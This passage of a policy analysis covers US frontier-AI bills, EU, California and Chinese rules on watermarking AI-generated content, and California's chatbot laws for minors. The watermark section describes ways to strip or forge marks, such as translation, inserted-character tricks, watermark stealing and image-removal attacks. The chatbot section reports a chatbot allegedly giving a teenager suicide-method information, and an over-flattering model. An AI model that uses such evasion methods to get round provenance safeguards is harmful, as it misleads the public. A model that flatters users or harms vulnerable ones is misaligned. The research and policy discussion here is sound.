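Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. It grew out of their longer discussion draft of June 4, which would have required a published "frontier AI framework", the phrase California used, and defined a catastrophe by the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that lawyers at DLA Piper thought the draft appeared to draw on laws in California, New York and Illinois. So an idea that began as one company's policy reached a federal bill through state law in less than three years.

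But the June draft went well beyond what companies had volunteered. It would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. The FRONTIER Act would still require independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order against developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

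Senators were meanwhile discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The main negotiators were Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, the Commerce Secretary would be able to demand evidence that a company was taking reasonable steps, and to send government auditors to test its products.

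| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft | Senate talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Independent audits | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Government auditors |
| Who could stop a model | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Government, with a right to challenge it in court |
| Conflicting state laws | Overridden on audits, transparency and incident reports | Overridden in part | Unenforceable for certain risks |
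| Status in early December 2026 | In committee, with a rewrite under way | No announced sponsor | No agreed text |

Voluntary practice could matter more under a duty of care than under either of the other proposals. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". If Congress left the term undefined, officials and judges would probably look at what other developers do, as courts do in negligence cases. A developer would then have to explain why it had no misuse filter or outside evaluators when its competitors did.

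The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated and that the parties had not yet agreed on a bill (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In November he said he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. By then Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on his committee, had published her own framework.

In the House, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was instead rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would leave stricter state laws in place, expand incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. These changes would move the bill further from what developers already do and possibly from what Republicans will support.

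Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements based on what a model can do. But the Associated Press reported on December 4 that Congress still had not agreed on which ideas to include in a final bill, or on whether the bill should override state laws.

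President Trump is another obstacle. He said in September that existing powers were enough, which suggested he would not sign new rules. Democrats take control of both chambers in January with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Several Republicans have backed safety bills, but far fewer than that have signed on to the FRONTIER Act, which had 11 cosponsors from both parties in mid-November.

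Wiener won a seat in the House in November. His plans there include independently verified safety standards, with fines for companies that violate them.

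## Watermarks on AI-generated content

A watermark on AI-generated content is a hidden pattern that software can detect. Google has watermarked the text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024. OpenAI built a watermark for ChatGPT's text but decided not to release it. Since December 2, 2026, EU law has required both companies, and nearly everyone else who offers a generative AI system in Europe, to mark what their systems produce, including most text.

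Watermarks are a better test than safety frameworks of whether one company's example can settle a technical dispute. Many experts doubted that anyone could watermark text well enough to be useful, while few people doubted that developers could write safety frameworks. Researchers can also measure how well a watermark works by editing marked content and checking whether a detector still finds the mark.

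### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark slightly biases this choice. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues at the University of Maryland described a simple method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Software uses the preceding token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones a little more likely. The division changes at every step, so a reader sees nothing odd. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the divisions and count the green tokens to check for the watermark.

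Suppose half of the vocabulary is green at each step, and the watermarked model uses 65 percent green tokens. Somebody who knows nothing about the watermark will use about 50 percent by chance. In a text of *T* tokens, the model's expected surplus of green tokens over chance is 0.15 × *T*, while the random variation (the standard deviation) is 0.5 × √*T*. The surplus grows faster than the variation, so longer watermarked texts are easier to identify.

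| Text from the watermarked model | Green tokens expected | Chance that unmarked text has at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 130 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 200 tokens, with edits that disrupt half of the pattern | 115 | 1 in 50 |
| 40 tokens, unedited | 26 | 1 in 25 |

Suppose a university checks 10,000 short essays of 200 tokens each, all written by students without help. If it treats 115 or more green tokens as proof of cheating, it will wrongly flag about 200 of them. If it raises the threshold to 130, it will probably flag none, but it will also miss about half of unedited AI essays and nearly all edited ones.

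Editing badly damages a watermark because each token determines how the vocabulary is divided for the next one, so replacing a single word can disrupt the pattern in two places. Watermarking also works only where the model has a choice of words. When only one continuation makes sense, as in a quotation or much computer code, changing the probabilities either does nothing or causes a mistake.

### Image watermarks and signed metadata

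Images leave far more room for a hidden pattern. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains over three million color values, and a program can change many of them slightly without anyone noticing. Developers typically train one neural network to hide the pattern and another to find it, even if someone has cropped or compressed the picture.

The main alternative to a watermark is signed metadata, which is information attached to a file. The provider records that its system made the image and adds a digital signature, which lets others check who made the record and whether anyone has changed it since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the leading standard.

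Signed metadata rarely leads to a false accusation, but it is easy to lose. A screenshot does not copy it, and many websites delete it when someone uploads a file. In October 2025, *Washington Post* reporters uploaded a fake video to eight platforms. The video was made with OpenAI's Sora and contained signed metadata, but only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was artificial.

A watermark can survive a screenshot, but it holds less information than metadata, and often only the developer's own detector can read it. Plain text that a user copies from a chatbot cannot carry metadata, so the main alternative to watermarking text is for the developer to keep a record of everything its model writes, which raises privacy concerns.

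### The dispute in 2024

Google DeepMind published the most impressive evidence for text watermarks in October 2024. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al.) describes SynthID-Text, the system Google uses in Gemini. At each step, the model draws several candidate tokens from its usual probabilities. The candidates compete in a knockout tournament, in which secret random scores decide each match, and the model outputs the winner. High-scoring tokens therefore appear more often than they would by chance, and a detector checks for this excess.

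Google sent a random share of real Gemini requests to a watermarked version of the model and compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01 percent between the two versions and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02 percent, both within the range of chance. The experiment showed that a company can watermark text in a widely used product without making its answers noticeably worse. It did not measure how often a detector would recognize those answers after users had rewritten them, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged that editing and paraphrasing weaken the watermark.

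OpenAI had made a different decision. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that the company had a text watermark that had been ready for about a year and was 99.9 percent effective on long enough passages. OpenAI confirmed that it had such a method and said the mark survived local rewording but was easy to remove by translating the text or having another model rewrite it. A user could also ask the model to put a special character between all the words and then delete the characters. OpenAI also worried that a detector would stigmatize people who use ChatGPT for help writing in a second language.

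The newspaper also reported a company survey in which nearly 30 percent of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. This gives a company a reason to hold back even a watermark that works perfectly, though a mandate covering every competitor would largely remove that reason. The weaknesses OpenAI described were real, but its decision was therefore fairly weak evidence that text watermarks were infeasible.

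Theorists had meanwhile shown that no watermark can resist every attack. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved a version of this for an attacker with two tools, one that makes small random changes to a text and one that judges whether the result is still as good. The attacker, who doesn't need the watermark's key, changes the text repeatedly and keeps only the changes that preserve its quality. After enough steps, the text is about as good as the original but otherwise almost unrelated to it. A detector that rarely flags unmarked texts cannot flag most good texts, so it will probably not flag this one.

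This result rules out a watermark that nobody can remove, but it does not show that removal is always easy or that people will bother. In a follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people paraphrase watermarked text thoroughly. Their detector still needed only about 800 tokens on average to identify it, at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. So a student who rewrites watermarked text by hand may still be caught if it is a long essay, but probably not if it is one paragraph.

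Attackers could also forge watermarks. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev queried watermarked models and worked out enough of the hidden rules to imitate them. They could then put convincing marks on text the models had not written, which could make a real statement look like an AI fake. They could also remove marks, and succeeded at both more than 80 percent of the time for under $50.

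Google's experiment showed that a text watermark could run at scale without hurting quality, which few sceptics had denied. The sceptics doubted that the watermark would still work against someone trying to remove or fake it, and the experiment did not test that.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work has widened the gap between these two findings. In October 2025 Google DeepMind reported that it had used the image version of SynthID on more than ten billion images and video frames, which shows that marking images at scale is practical.

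But attacks on image watermarks also improved. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) presented an attack that works without access to the detector or knowledge of how the watermark works. It cut the detection rate of the most resistant scheme tested to 43 percent. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues won a removal contest at a leading machine learning conference by erasing 95.7 percent of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images. Ordinary users lack the contest entrants' expertise and time, so they will do worse, at least until someone packages the method into an app.

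Adoption was also narrower than Google's numbers suggest. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators for *Missing the Mark* (2025) and found that only 38 percent had adequate watermarking. The EU had passed its law by then, but the duty did not yet apply.

### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable" as artificial. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". In judging what is feasible, providers may take into account the limits of different kinds of content, "the costs of implementation and the generally acknowledged state of the art".

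The qualification about feasibility applies only to the second sentence. The EU therefore requires providers to mark their output in any case, but how well the mark has to work depends on what is feasible as the technology progresses. Watermarks, like automatic brakes, are easier to install than to make work well.

In guidelines adopted in July, the European Commission (2026) explained that a provider must supply both a mark and a way to detect it. If someone uses an AI system to make a fake picture of a friend for a private Christmas card, the provider still has to mark the picture, but the user doesn't have to label it. The guidelines exclude source code, single words, image captions and messages that only machines read from the marking duty. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input.

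In a May 2026 draft of the guidelines, the Commission defined a technically feasible solution as one that providers can implement with currently available technology in the system's technical setting. According to the law firm Covington, the Commission added that feasibility is "not dependent on the specific resources and capabilities of individual providers". A small company therefore could not call a watermark infeasible just because it had too few engineers. It could still cite the cost, which the Act lists separately, to justify a simpler one.

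### How EU law uses "state of the art"

Many EU laws use the phrase "state of the art", usually so that a duty can become stricter as technology improves, without the need for a new statute. For example, the EU's data protection regulation requires companies to consider the state of the art when they decide how to secure personal data. Article 50(2) uses a more cautious standard, the "generally acknowledged" state of the art.

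German law has long used similar phrases to set standards of different strictness. In a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, Germany's Constitutional Court distinguished three levels. The lowest, generally recognized technical rules, covers what most practitioners already accept. The second, the state of the art, can include advanced methods that the profession has not yet generally accepted. The highest, the state of science and technology, can require more than industry can currently do. The AI Act's wording seems to fall between the lowest two levels, although no EU court has yet interpreted it.

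EU pollution law requires factories to use the "best available techniques". A technique is available if somebody has developed it on a scale that lets the industry adopt it at a viable cost. One working plant could be strong evidence of that, as under the American water law. One company's success counts for less under the watermark rule, because others in the field also have to acknowledge it. Each new adopter makes that acknowledgment easier to show, so voluntary adoption can raise the legal standard without new legislation.

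### From the first draft to the final code

Since the Act does not say which techniques are good enough, the Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice. Companies can sign the code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply. Developers of AI systems and watermarks, academics, and civil society groups took part in the drafting. The experts finished two drafts and a final version in six months.

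| | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final code, June 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of marking | Several, for all content | At least two | Two for most content, one for plain text and some closed products |
| Very short text | Open question | Exempt where a watermark would be unreliable | Exempt up to 200 tokens |
| Keeping fingerprints or logs of output | Required where necessary | Optional | Optional |
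| Detecting AI content that has lost its mark | Required | Optional | Optional, because methods are not mature |
| Companies that supply only a model | Binding duties | Encouraged to mark | Encouraged to mark |

In the first draft, published by the European Commission (2025), the experts asked for advice on feasible ways to mark software code and very short texts. The Commission later excluded code. Slaughter and May, a law firm, considers the retreat from requirements for model suppliers a significant change, but notes that it fits the Act, whose duties cover only complete AI systems.

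The experts also dropped a requirement that technology companies would have found hard to meet jointly. The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) would have required providers to add a second watermark to images, audio and video, readable by anyone, that would point to the right detector. In the final version, this became one of several ways to make detectors work together, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

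The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark for images, audio, video, and text inside files such as PDFs. The metadata gives reliable details but can be stripped out, in which case the watermark may still be there. Plain text needs only a watermark.

The threshold of 200 tokens, about 150 English words, makes statistical sense, because in the example above an unedited text of that length stood out clearly from chance and one of 40 tokens did not. But most social media posts are shorter than 150 words. A campaign that floods a platform with AI-written comments may therefore never produce a text that needs a watermark, although large-scale manipulation is one of the risks the code is meant to address.

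Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledged that text watermarks may work poorly even above the threshold. Providers usually have to offer the public a free detector, but they may restrict the one for plain text to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and the police, because it could give misleading results. The restriction is supposed to end when better methods appear. Until then, teachers may not be able to check essays, the use that attracted the most attention when OpenAI's watermark became public.

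The code lists the changes that a mark should withstand, including screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing and repeated translation. It treats the last two as typical processing, although OpenAI had named translation as an easy way to defeat its own watermarking method. The phrase "to the extent technically feasible" is therefore very important. The code also asks for "low error rates" without giving a number. Until recognized benchmarks exist, providers test their marks mostly against their own.

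A regulator would find it hard to prove that a provider had violated such a standard. If a watermark disappears when text is translated into French and back, the provider can reply that no available watermark does better. The regulator could rebut this if a competitor's watermark survived the same test. A provider with an unusually good watermark could therefore raise the standard for everyone, and the ratchet effect suggests that it might hesitate to publish its results.

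### Whether deployed systems influenced the rules

There is some indirect evidence that working products influenced the code. In the second draft, Bontcheva and colleagues justified layered marking by "practical experience" as well as scientific reports, expert advice and emerging standards. In the final version, they referred to scientific reports and the state of the art, but not to practical experience. The commitments for providers do not name SynthID or any other deployed product. The European Commission says that the drafting also took account of studies it had commissioned, and companies with watermarks in use took part, so the experts knew about these systems.

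The code's terms are better evidence of whether voluntary adoption influenced it. The code relies on signed metadata, the only technique for which it recognizes established standards. It requires mature techniques and leaves immature ones optional, which would have been hard to do without examples of both. If no company had ever watermarked its images, the experts might have required only metadata, at least at first.

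Deployed watermarking systems explain much less about why the duty exists. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required people who published deepfakes to disclose them, but it did not require AI providers to mark their output. By December 2023, legislators had agreed to add that duty. Five months earlier, seven AI companies had promised the White House to develop watermarks or similar tools, but only for audio and visual content. Google began watermarking Gemini's text in 2024 and published its results that October, when the Act was already in force.

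For images, the EU required something that leading companies had promised or had just begun to do. For text, the main public evidence that watermarks could work at scale came after the EU had adopted the mandate. The text requirement was therefore technology-forcing, but only mildly, because under the second sentence of Article 50(2) a provider doesn't have to do better than the technology allows.

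### Who signed, and what applies now

According to the European Commission's list, 103 organizations had signed the part of the code for providers by November 18, 2026. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. Amazon, Apple, Midjourney and xAI are not on the list. The total makes support look broader than it is, since the signatories also include Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona.

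Meta signed the EU's code of practice on transparency, although it had refused to sign the EU's 2025 code for general-purpose models. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), the company's European policy chief connects the decision to the labels that Meta has put on AI content since 2024. Companies seem more willing to sign a code whose commitments are close to what they already do.

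Providers also have a practical reason to sign. As with the 2025 code, a provider that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate, and in this case authorities in different countries may judge those methods separately. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company thinks the code is easy to follow. When Google signed, it warned that the EU was adding complex rules while "technical solutions are still evolving" (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*).

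The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, to systems released on or after that date. Older systems, including most of the products people were using, had until December 2 to comply, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains. It is too early to know how many providers comply. Repeating the study of 50 image generators would be a good first test, particularly for small companies that have not signed.

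Signatories have until February 2, 2027, to make their watermark detectors work together. Currently, someone who finds a suspicious picture may have to try Google's, OpenAI's, and Meta's detectors separately, and a negative result means only that the picture lacks that company's watermark. Under the code, providers can route queries to the right detector through a standard interface, add a readable pointer to the content, or run a joint detector.

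The industry may also converge on one company's method. Massin reports that Google is working with OpenAI, Apple, NVIDIA, ElevenLabs and Kakao on watermarking tools that use SynthID. OpenAI had declined to release its own text watermark two years earlier, so its participation suggests that competitors can follow a leader's example, although they also had a legal deadline. Widespread use of SynthID could give Google some of the power that SawStop had over other toolmakers. But the code accepts any technique that performs well enough, and Google has released the source code for its text watermark, so its competitors have more alternatives than the toolmakers did.

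### California and China

California passed its AI Transparency Act in September 2024 and later postponed it until August 2, 2026, the same day the EU's duty began. The law requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio and to offer a free tool to detect it. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible", and consistent with widely accepted industry standards.

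China's rules took effect on September 1, 2025, almost a year earlier. They require visible or audible labels on AI content that might mislead the public, including text, and hidden labels in the metadata of files. They encourage companies to add watermarks but don't require it. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden labels and tell users when they find one. If the label is missing but the platform sees other signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI content.

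| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Watermark above 200 tokens under the code | Not covered | Visible label |
| Images, audio and video | Metadata and watermark under the code | Hidden disclosure | Visible or audible label, and metadata |
| Role of feasibility | Limits how well the mark must work | Limits how hard the mark must be to remove, and what it must say | No general exception |
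| Watermarks | Required under the code | One way to comply | Encouraged |

China can do without a general exception for feasibility because it requires only labels and metadata, which any company can add. Any user can also crop out the label or delete the metadata, so China prohibits removing them and requires platforms to look for AI content. California left out text, where the technical doubts were greatest. The EU included text and used its clause on feasibility to deal with those doubts.

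All three governments therefore avoided, in different ways, requiring a mark that nobody can remove. None had to decide whether the sceptics or Google were right about watermarking text. The evidence from deployed systems was good enough to justify a duty to mark, and the laws were flexible enough to work even if the sceptics are right about robustness.

### Models that anyone can download

Flexible wording does not help much with open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. Google can watermark Gemini's text because it controls how the tokens are chosen, but with an open-weight model, the user controls that step. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022 with a watermark that users could turn off by disabling one line of code.

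A developer can instead try to train the watermark into the model's weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods and found that none was durable. The watermarks did not reliably survive changes such as further training, compressing the model or merging it with another. Users often make these changes for reasons unrelated to watermarks.

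The EU's rules only partly address this problem. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a complete AI system has to mark its output even if it is free and open-source. A model released on its own does not have to, although the Commission encourages its developer to build in a mark. Someone who turns the model into a product for the European market becomes responsible for marking, but someone who runs it at home for private purposes generally does not. A signatory that releases an open-source system has to ask users in the documentation not to remove the metadata, but this request will not stop users who want to remove it.

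California goes a bit further by requiring providers that license their systems to make licensees keep the marking function. A provider must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. From 2027, websites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer systems that lack the required disclosures. This could make unmarked image generators harder to find, but it would not affect copies people already have.

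Google, OpenAI and Meta watermark images on systems they control. However many images they mark, this cannot show whether watermarking would work for developers who release downloadable weights. Their adoption may even make detection results easier to misread. As more well-known systems mark their output, people may start to treat an unmarked picture as real, which would help anyone who makes fakes with a model that leaves no mark.

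## Chatbot protections for minors and people in crisis

AI companies and legislators began to protect vulnerable chatbot users after families sued. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods. By September 2026 California had passed two laws on "companion chatbots", and the largest companies had introduced many of the protections these laws require.

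California defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition covers apps sold as friends or romantic partners, and probably general assistants such as ChatGPT.

### How the protections work

The most common protection is crisis detection. The chatbot, or a separate program that reads the conversation, looks for signs that the user may be thinking about suicide. If there are any, the chatbot is supposed to respond supportively, refuse to discuss methods and show the number of a crisis line. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending some of these conversations to its reasoning models in September 2025. These models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI says they apply its safety guidelines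 more consistently.

Other protections depend on the user's age. Many children enter a false birth date, so in January 2026 OpenAI began estimating age from behaviour, such as the times of day when someone uses the account. If the system estimates that a user is probably under 18, it applies the settings for teenagers. Adults wrongly classified as minors can prove their age with a selfie.

Parental controls let parents link their account to their teenager's. OpenAI's version lets parents turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and notifies them if the system detects that the teenager is in acute distress. These controls don't protect teenagers whose parents never set them up or who open a second account.

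Character.AI went furthest, announcing in October 2025 that it would close open-ended chat to everyone under 18. A company that does this doesn't have to detect crises in children's conversations, but it still has to determine which users are under 18. The ban also takes open-ended chat away from teenagers who found it comforting and came to no harm.

### How often crisis detection fails

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change materially.

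OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 percent of them, compared with 77 percent for the version from that August. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause mistakes, so the remaining 9 percent is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The company estimated that unsatisfactory responses in ordinary use had fallen by 65 percent, but it did not publish the rate before or after.

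Clinicians who compared 630 responses found 52 percent fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. But across mental health topics, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a response was desirable. A regulator that required 95 percent of responses to be desirable would first have to define what counts as desirable.

Detecting rare events also produces many false alarms. Suppose 150 of 100,000 users show explicit signs of suicidal intent in a given week, and a company can choose between two hypothetical detector settings. The sensitive setting catches 90 percent of these users and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The strict setting catches 70 percent and wrongly flags 0.1 percent.

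| Setting | At-risk users found | At-risk users missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 135 | 15 | About 1,000 |
| Strict | 105 | 45 | About 100 |

The sensitive setting is clearly better if the system only shows a hotline number, since a false alarm takes up a few seconds of the user's time. But if the system alerts a parent, a thousand false alarms could do real damage, especially to teenagers who have reason to fear their parents. A detector can therefore be accurate enough for a mandate to show hotline numbers but not for a mandate to alert parents.

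### Lawsuits, company measures and laws

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Setzer's mother sues Character.AI. The company announces a pop-up with a crisis line number. |
| December 2024 | A Texas family sues Character.AI over its chatbots' conversations with their autistic son. |
| March 2025 | A version of California's SB 243 would require a crisis protocol, regular reminders that the chatbot is not human, and audits. |
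| May 2025 | New York passes a companion chatbot law, which takes effect in November. |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI. |
| September 2025 | OpenAI announces parental controls. Meta stops its chatbots from discussing self-harm with teenagers. The Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into several companies. |
| October 13, 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 243 and vetoes AB 1064, a stricter bill. |
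| October 28, 2025 | US senators introduce the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI announces its ban on open-ended chat for minors. |
| December 2025 | Attorneys general from 42 states and territories ask 13 companies for stronger safeguards. |
| Early 2026 | SB 243's main duties take effect. OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media propose a ballot measure on chatbots, then put it on hold. |
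| September 10, 2026 | Newsom signs SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. |
| July 1, 2027 | Most of SB 1119's duties take effect. |

New York's law requires a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. The state's legislature has since passed a second bill, S 9051. Supporters of SB 1119 told California legislators that S 9051 builds on AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed, so AB 1064 may have influenced legislation in New York more than in California.

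The order of events differs from one protection to another. Character.AI was showing a crisis line number about a year before SB 243 became law, and OpenAI already trained ChatGPT to refer people to crisis lines. Parental controls also came about a year before the law that requires them, but OpenAI announced its controls only days after the Raine lawsuit and eight days before the California Assembly passed SB 243. With the bill that close to passage, OpenAI may have acted because it expected a mandate, which would be reverse causation.

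The lawsuits better explain both the company measures and the laws. *Companion chatbots* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1119, lists safeguards at six companies and describes them as responses to "lawsuits and growing concerns over harms to children". Legislators cited the same deaths as reasons for their bills. California would very likely have passed SB 243 even if OpenAI had announced nothing in September 2025; the bill had included its crisis protocol since at least March.

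Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors has not become a general rule in California. SB 1119 lets companies admit minors if they provide the required protections. But another new law prohibits companies for four years from making or selling toys with chatbots for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

### What SB 243 added to existing practice

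SB 243 mostly required what the largest companies were already doing. The table compares the statute, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), with those companies' practices when Newsom signed it.

| SB 243 | Practice by October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, with referrals to a crisis service | OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta already referred users to help |
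| Details of the protocol on the company's website | Up to each company |
| Reminder to known minors every three hours to take a break, and that the chatbot is AI | OpenAI had added break reminders to long sessions |
| Reasonable measures against sexual images and suggestions for known minors | Meta had blocked inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers |
| Annual report on crisis referrals, from July 2027 | No general practice |
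| At least $1,000 in damages per violation for a person whom the violation injures | None |

Some companies had already gone beyond the law, which did not require parental controls or age estimation. The law even gave companies a reason not to estimate age, because its special protections for minors applied only if a company knew that a user was a minor.

Early versions of SB 243 would have required regular outside audits and barred chatbots from encouraging people to use them more. According to the California Legislature's final analysis, *Companion chatbots* (2025), Assembly amendments significantly narrowed the bill and removed the audits.

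SB 1119 goes much further (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). By default, children can use a chatbot for one hour per session and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not use its memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions or using excessive flattery. They must also assess a new or substantially modified chatbot's risks to children before releasing it. The law also brings back independent audits.

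The law may leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, and the duties that replace them start on July 1, 2027. Most California laws take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass, so unless another provision delays the deletion, neither set of duties will apply from January through June 2027. The general crisis protocol will still apply to users of all ages.

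OpenAI's practice probably influenced the content of SB 1119. The company's parental controls already combined linked accounts, limits on memory and alerts about acute distress, all of which appear in the law in some form. The ballot measure also gave OpenAI a direct way to shape the rules. Child safety groups objected to a company writing its own regulations, and Children Now complained that the measure had numerous loopholes. But committee staff wrote that SB 1119 sought to build on the measure's framework. OpenAI publicly supported the bill on the day Newsom signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

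OpenAI's practice is much less likely to explain why California passed a second law at all. In his veto message for AB 1064, months before OpenAI and Common Sense Media put forward their measure, Newsom promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026.

### Whether anyone cited company practice as proof

In the committee analyses of these bills, staff cited existing safeguards mainly as evidence that the companies were not doing enough. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2025) described such safeguards as "often easily manipulated". The privacy committee's analysis that month noted that OpenAI had withdrawn part of an update to GPT-4o after four days because the chatbot was too flattering. Staff used this example to show that general-purpose chatbots were dangerous too, though it could also have shown that a company can fix such a problem quickly. If adoption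 persuades legislators that a measure is feasible, we might expect them to make that kind of argument when they debate it.

Opponents of SB 243 rarely argued that its measures were technically impossible. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argued that the bill violated the First Amendment and was too vague. Industry groups called the bill's reminders unnecessary and burdensome for general-purpose models. They later objected to the penalty for failure rather than the measure itself, warning that a company might be sued if a technical glitch delayed a notice.

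Feasibility mattered more for AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit interactions with them. Newsom said in his veto message that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban on the use of these ...". A total ban would follow only if companies could not build a chatbot that met the standard. OpenAI's test results, published two weeks later, support his concern. Its model gave unsatisfactory responses in 9 percent of hard cases, so it was foreseeably capable of giving a harmful one, even if it rarely did.

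SB 1119 deals with this problem by requiring "reasonable measures" rather than a chatbot that never fails. It prohibits more behaviours than AB 1064 did, but it doesn't make every lapse a violation. The EU's watermark rule makes a similar compromise. It strictly requires content to be marked but sets a flexible standard for how well the mark must work.

Drafters also made the duty to alert parents less dependent on accurate detection. The June 2026 version would have required a company to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of any harm covered by the bill. In the final law, the duty applies to a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. The company can either notify the parent, if that would not endanger the child, or connect the child directly to a crisis line.

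Industry groups used voluntary practice as an argument against the mandate. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) says that companies routinely assess risks internally and that the bill's assessment requirement was too prescriptive. It also argues that the requirement would in effect make companies foresee and prevent all future harms, which "would not be possible". The final law is easier to comply with because one assessment can cover several similar chatbots and a company can reuse an assessment it made under another law.

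The Chamber made a stronger feasibility argument about audits. It said that few auditors were qualified, and that even researchers who had spent their careers studying how technology affects minors had not reached clear conclusions. Legislators had dropped audits from SB 243 in 2025 after similar complaints, but they required audits a year later. Political support had grown from a 28–5 vote when SB 243 first passed the Senate to 39–0 for SB 1119, and this probably mattered more than any new evidence that auditors could do the work.

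### The dispute over estimating age

Estimating age is hardest near the age limit, where it matters most. Suppose a system's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. A company could treat users as adults if their estimated age is at least 18, or it could require an estimate of at least 21 so that fewer minors are treated as adults.

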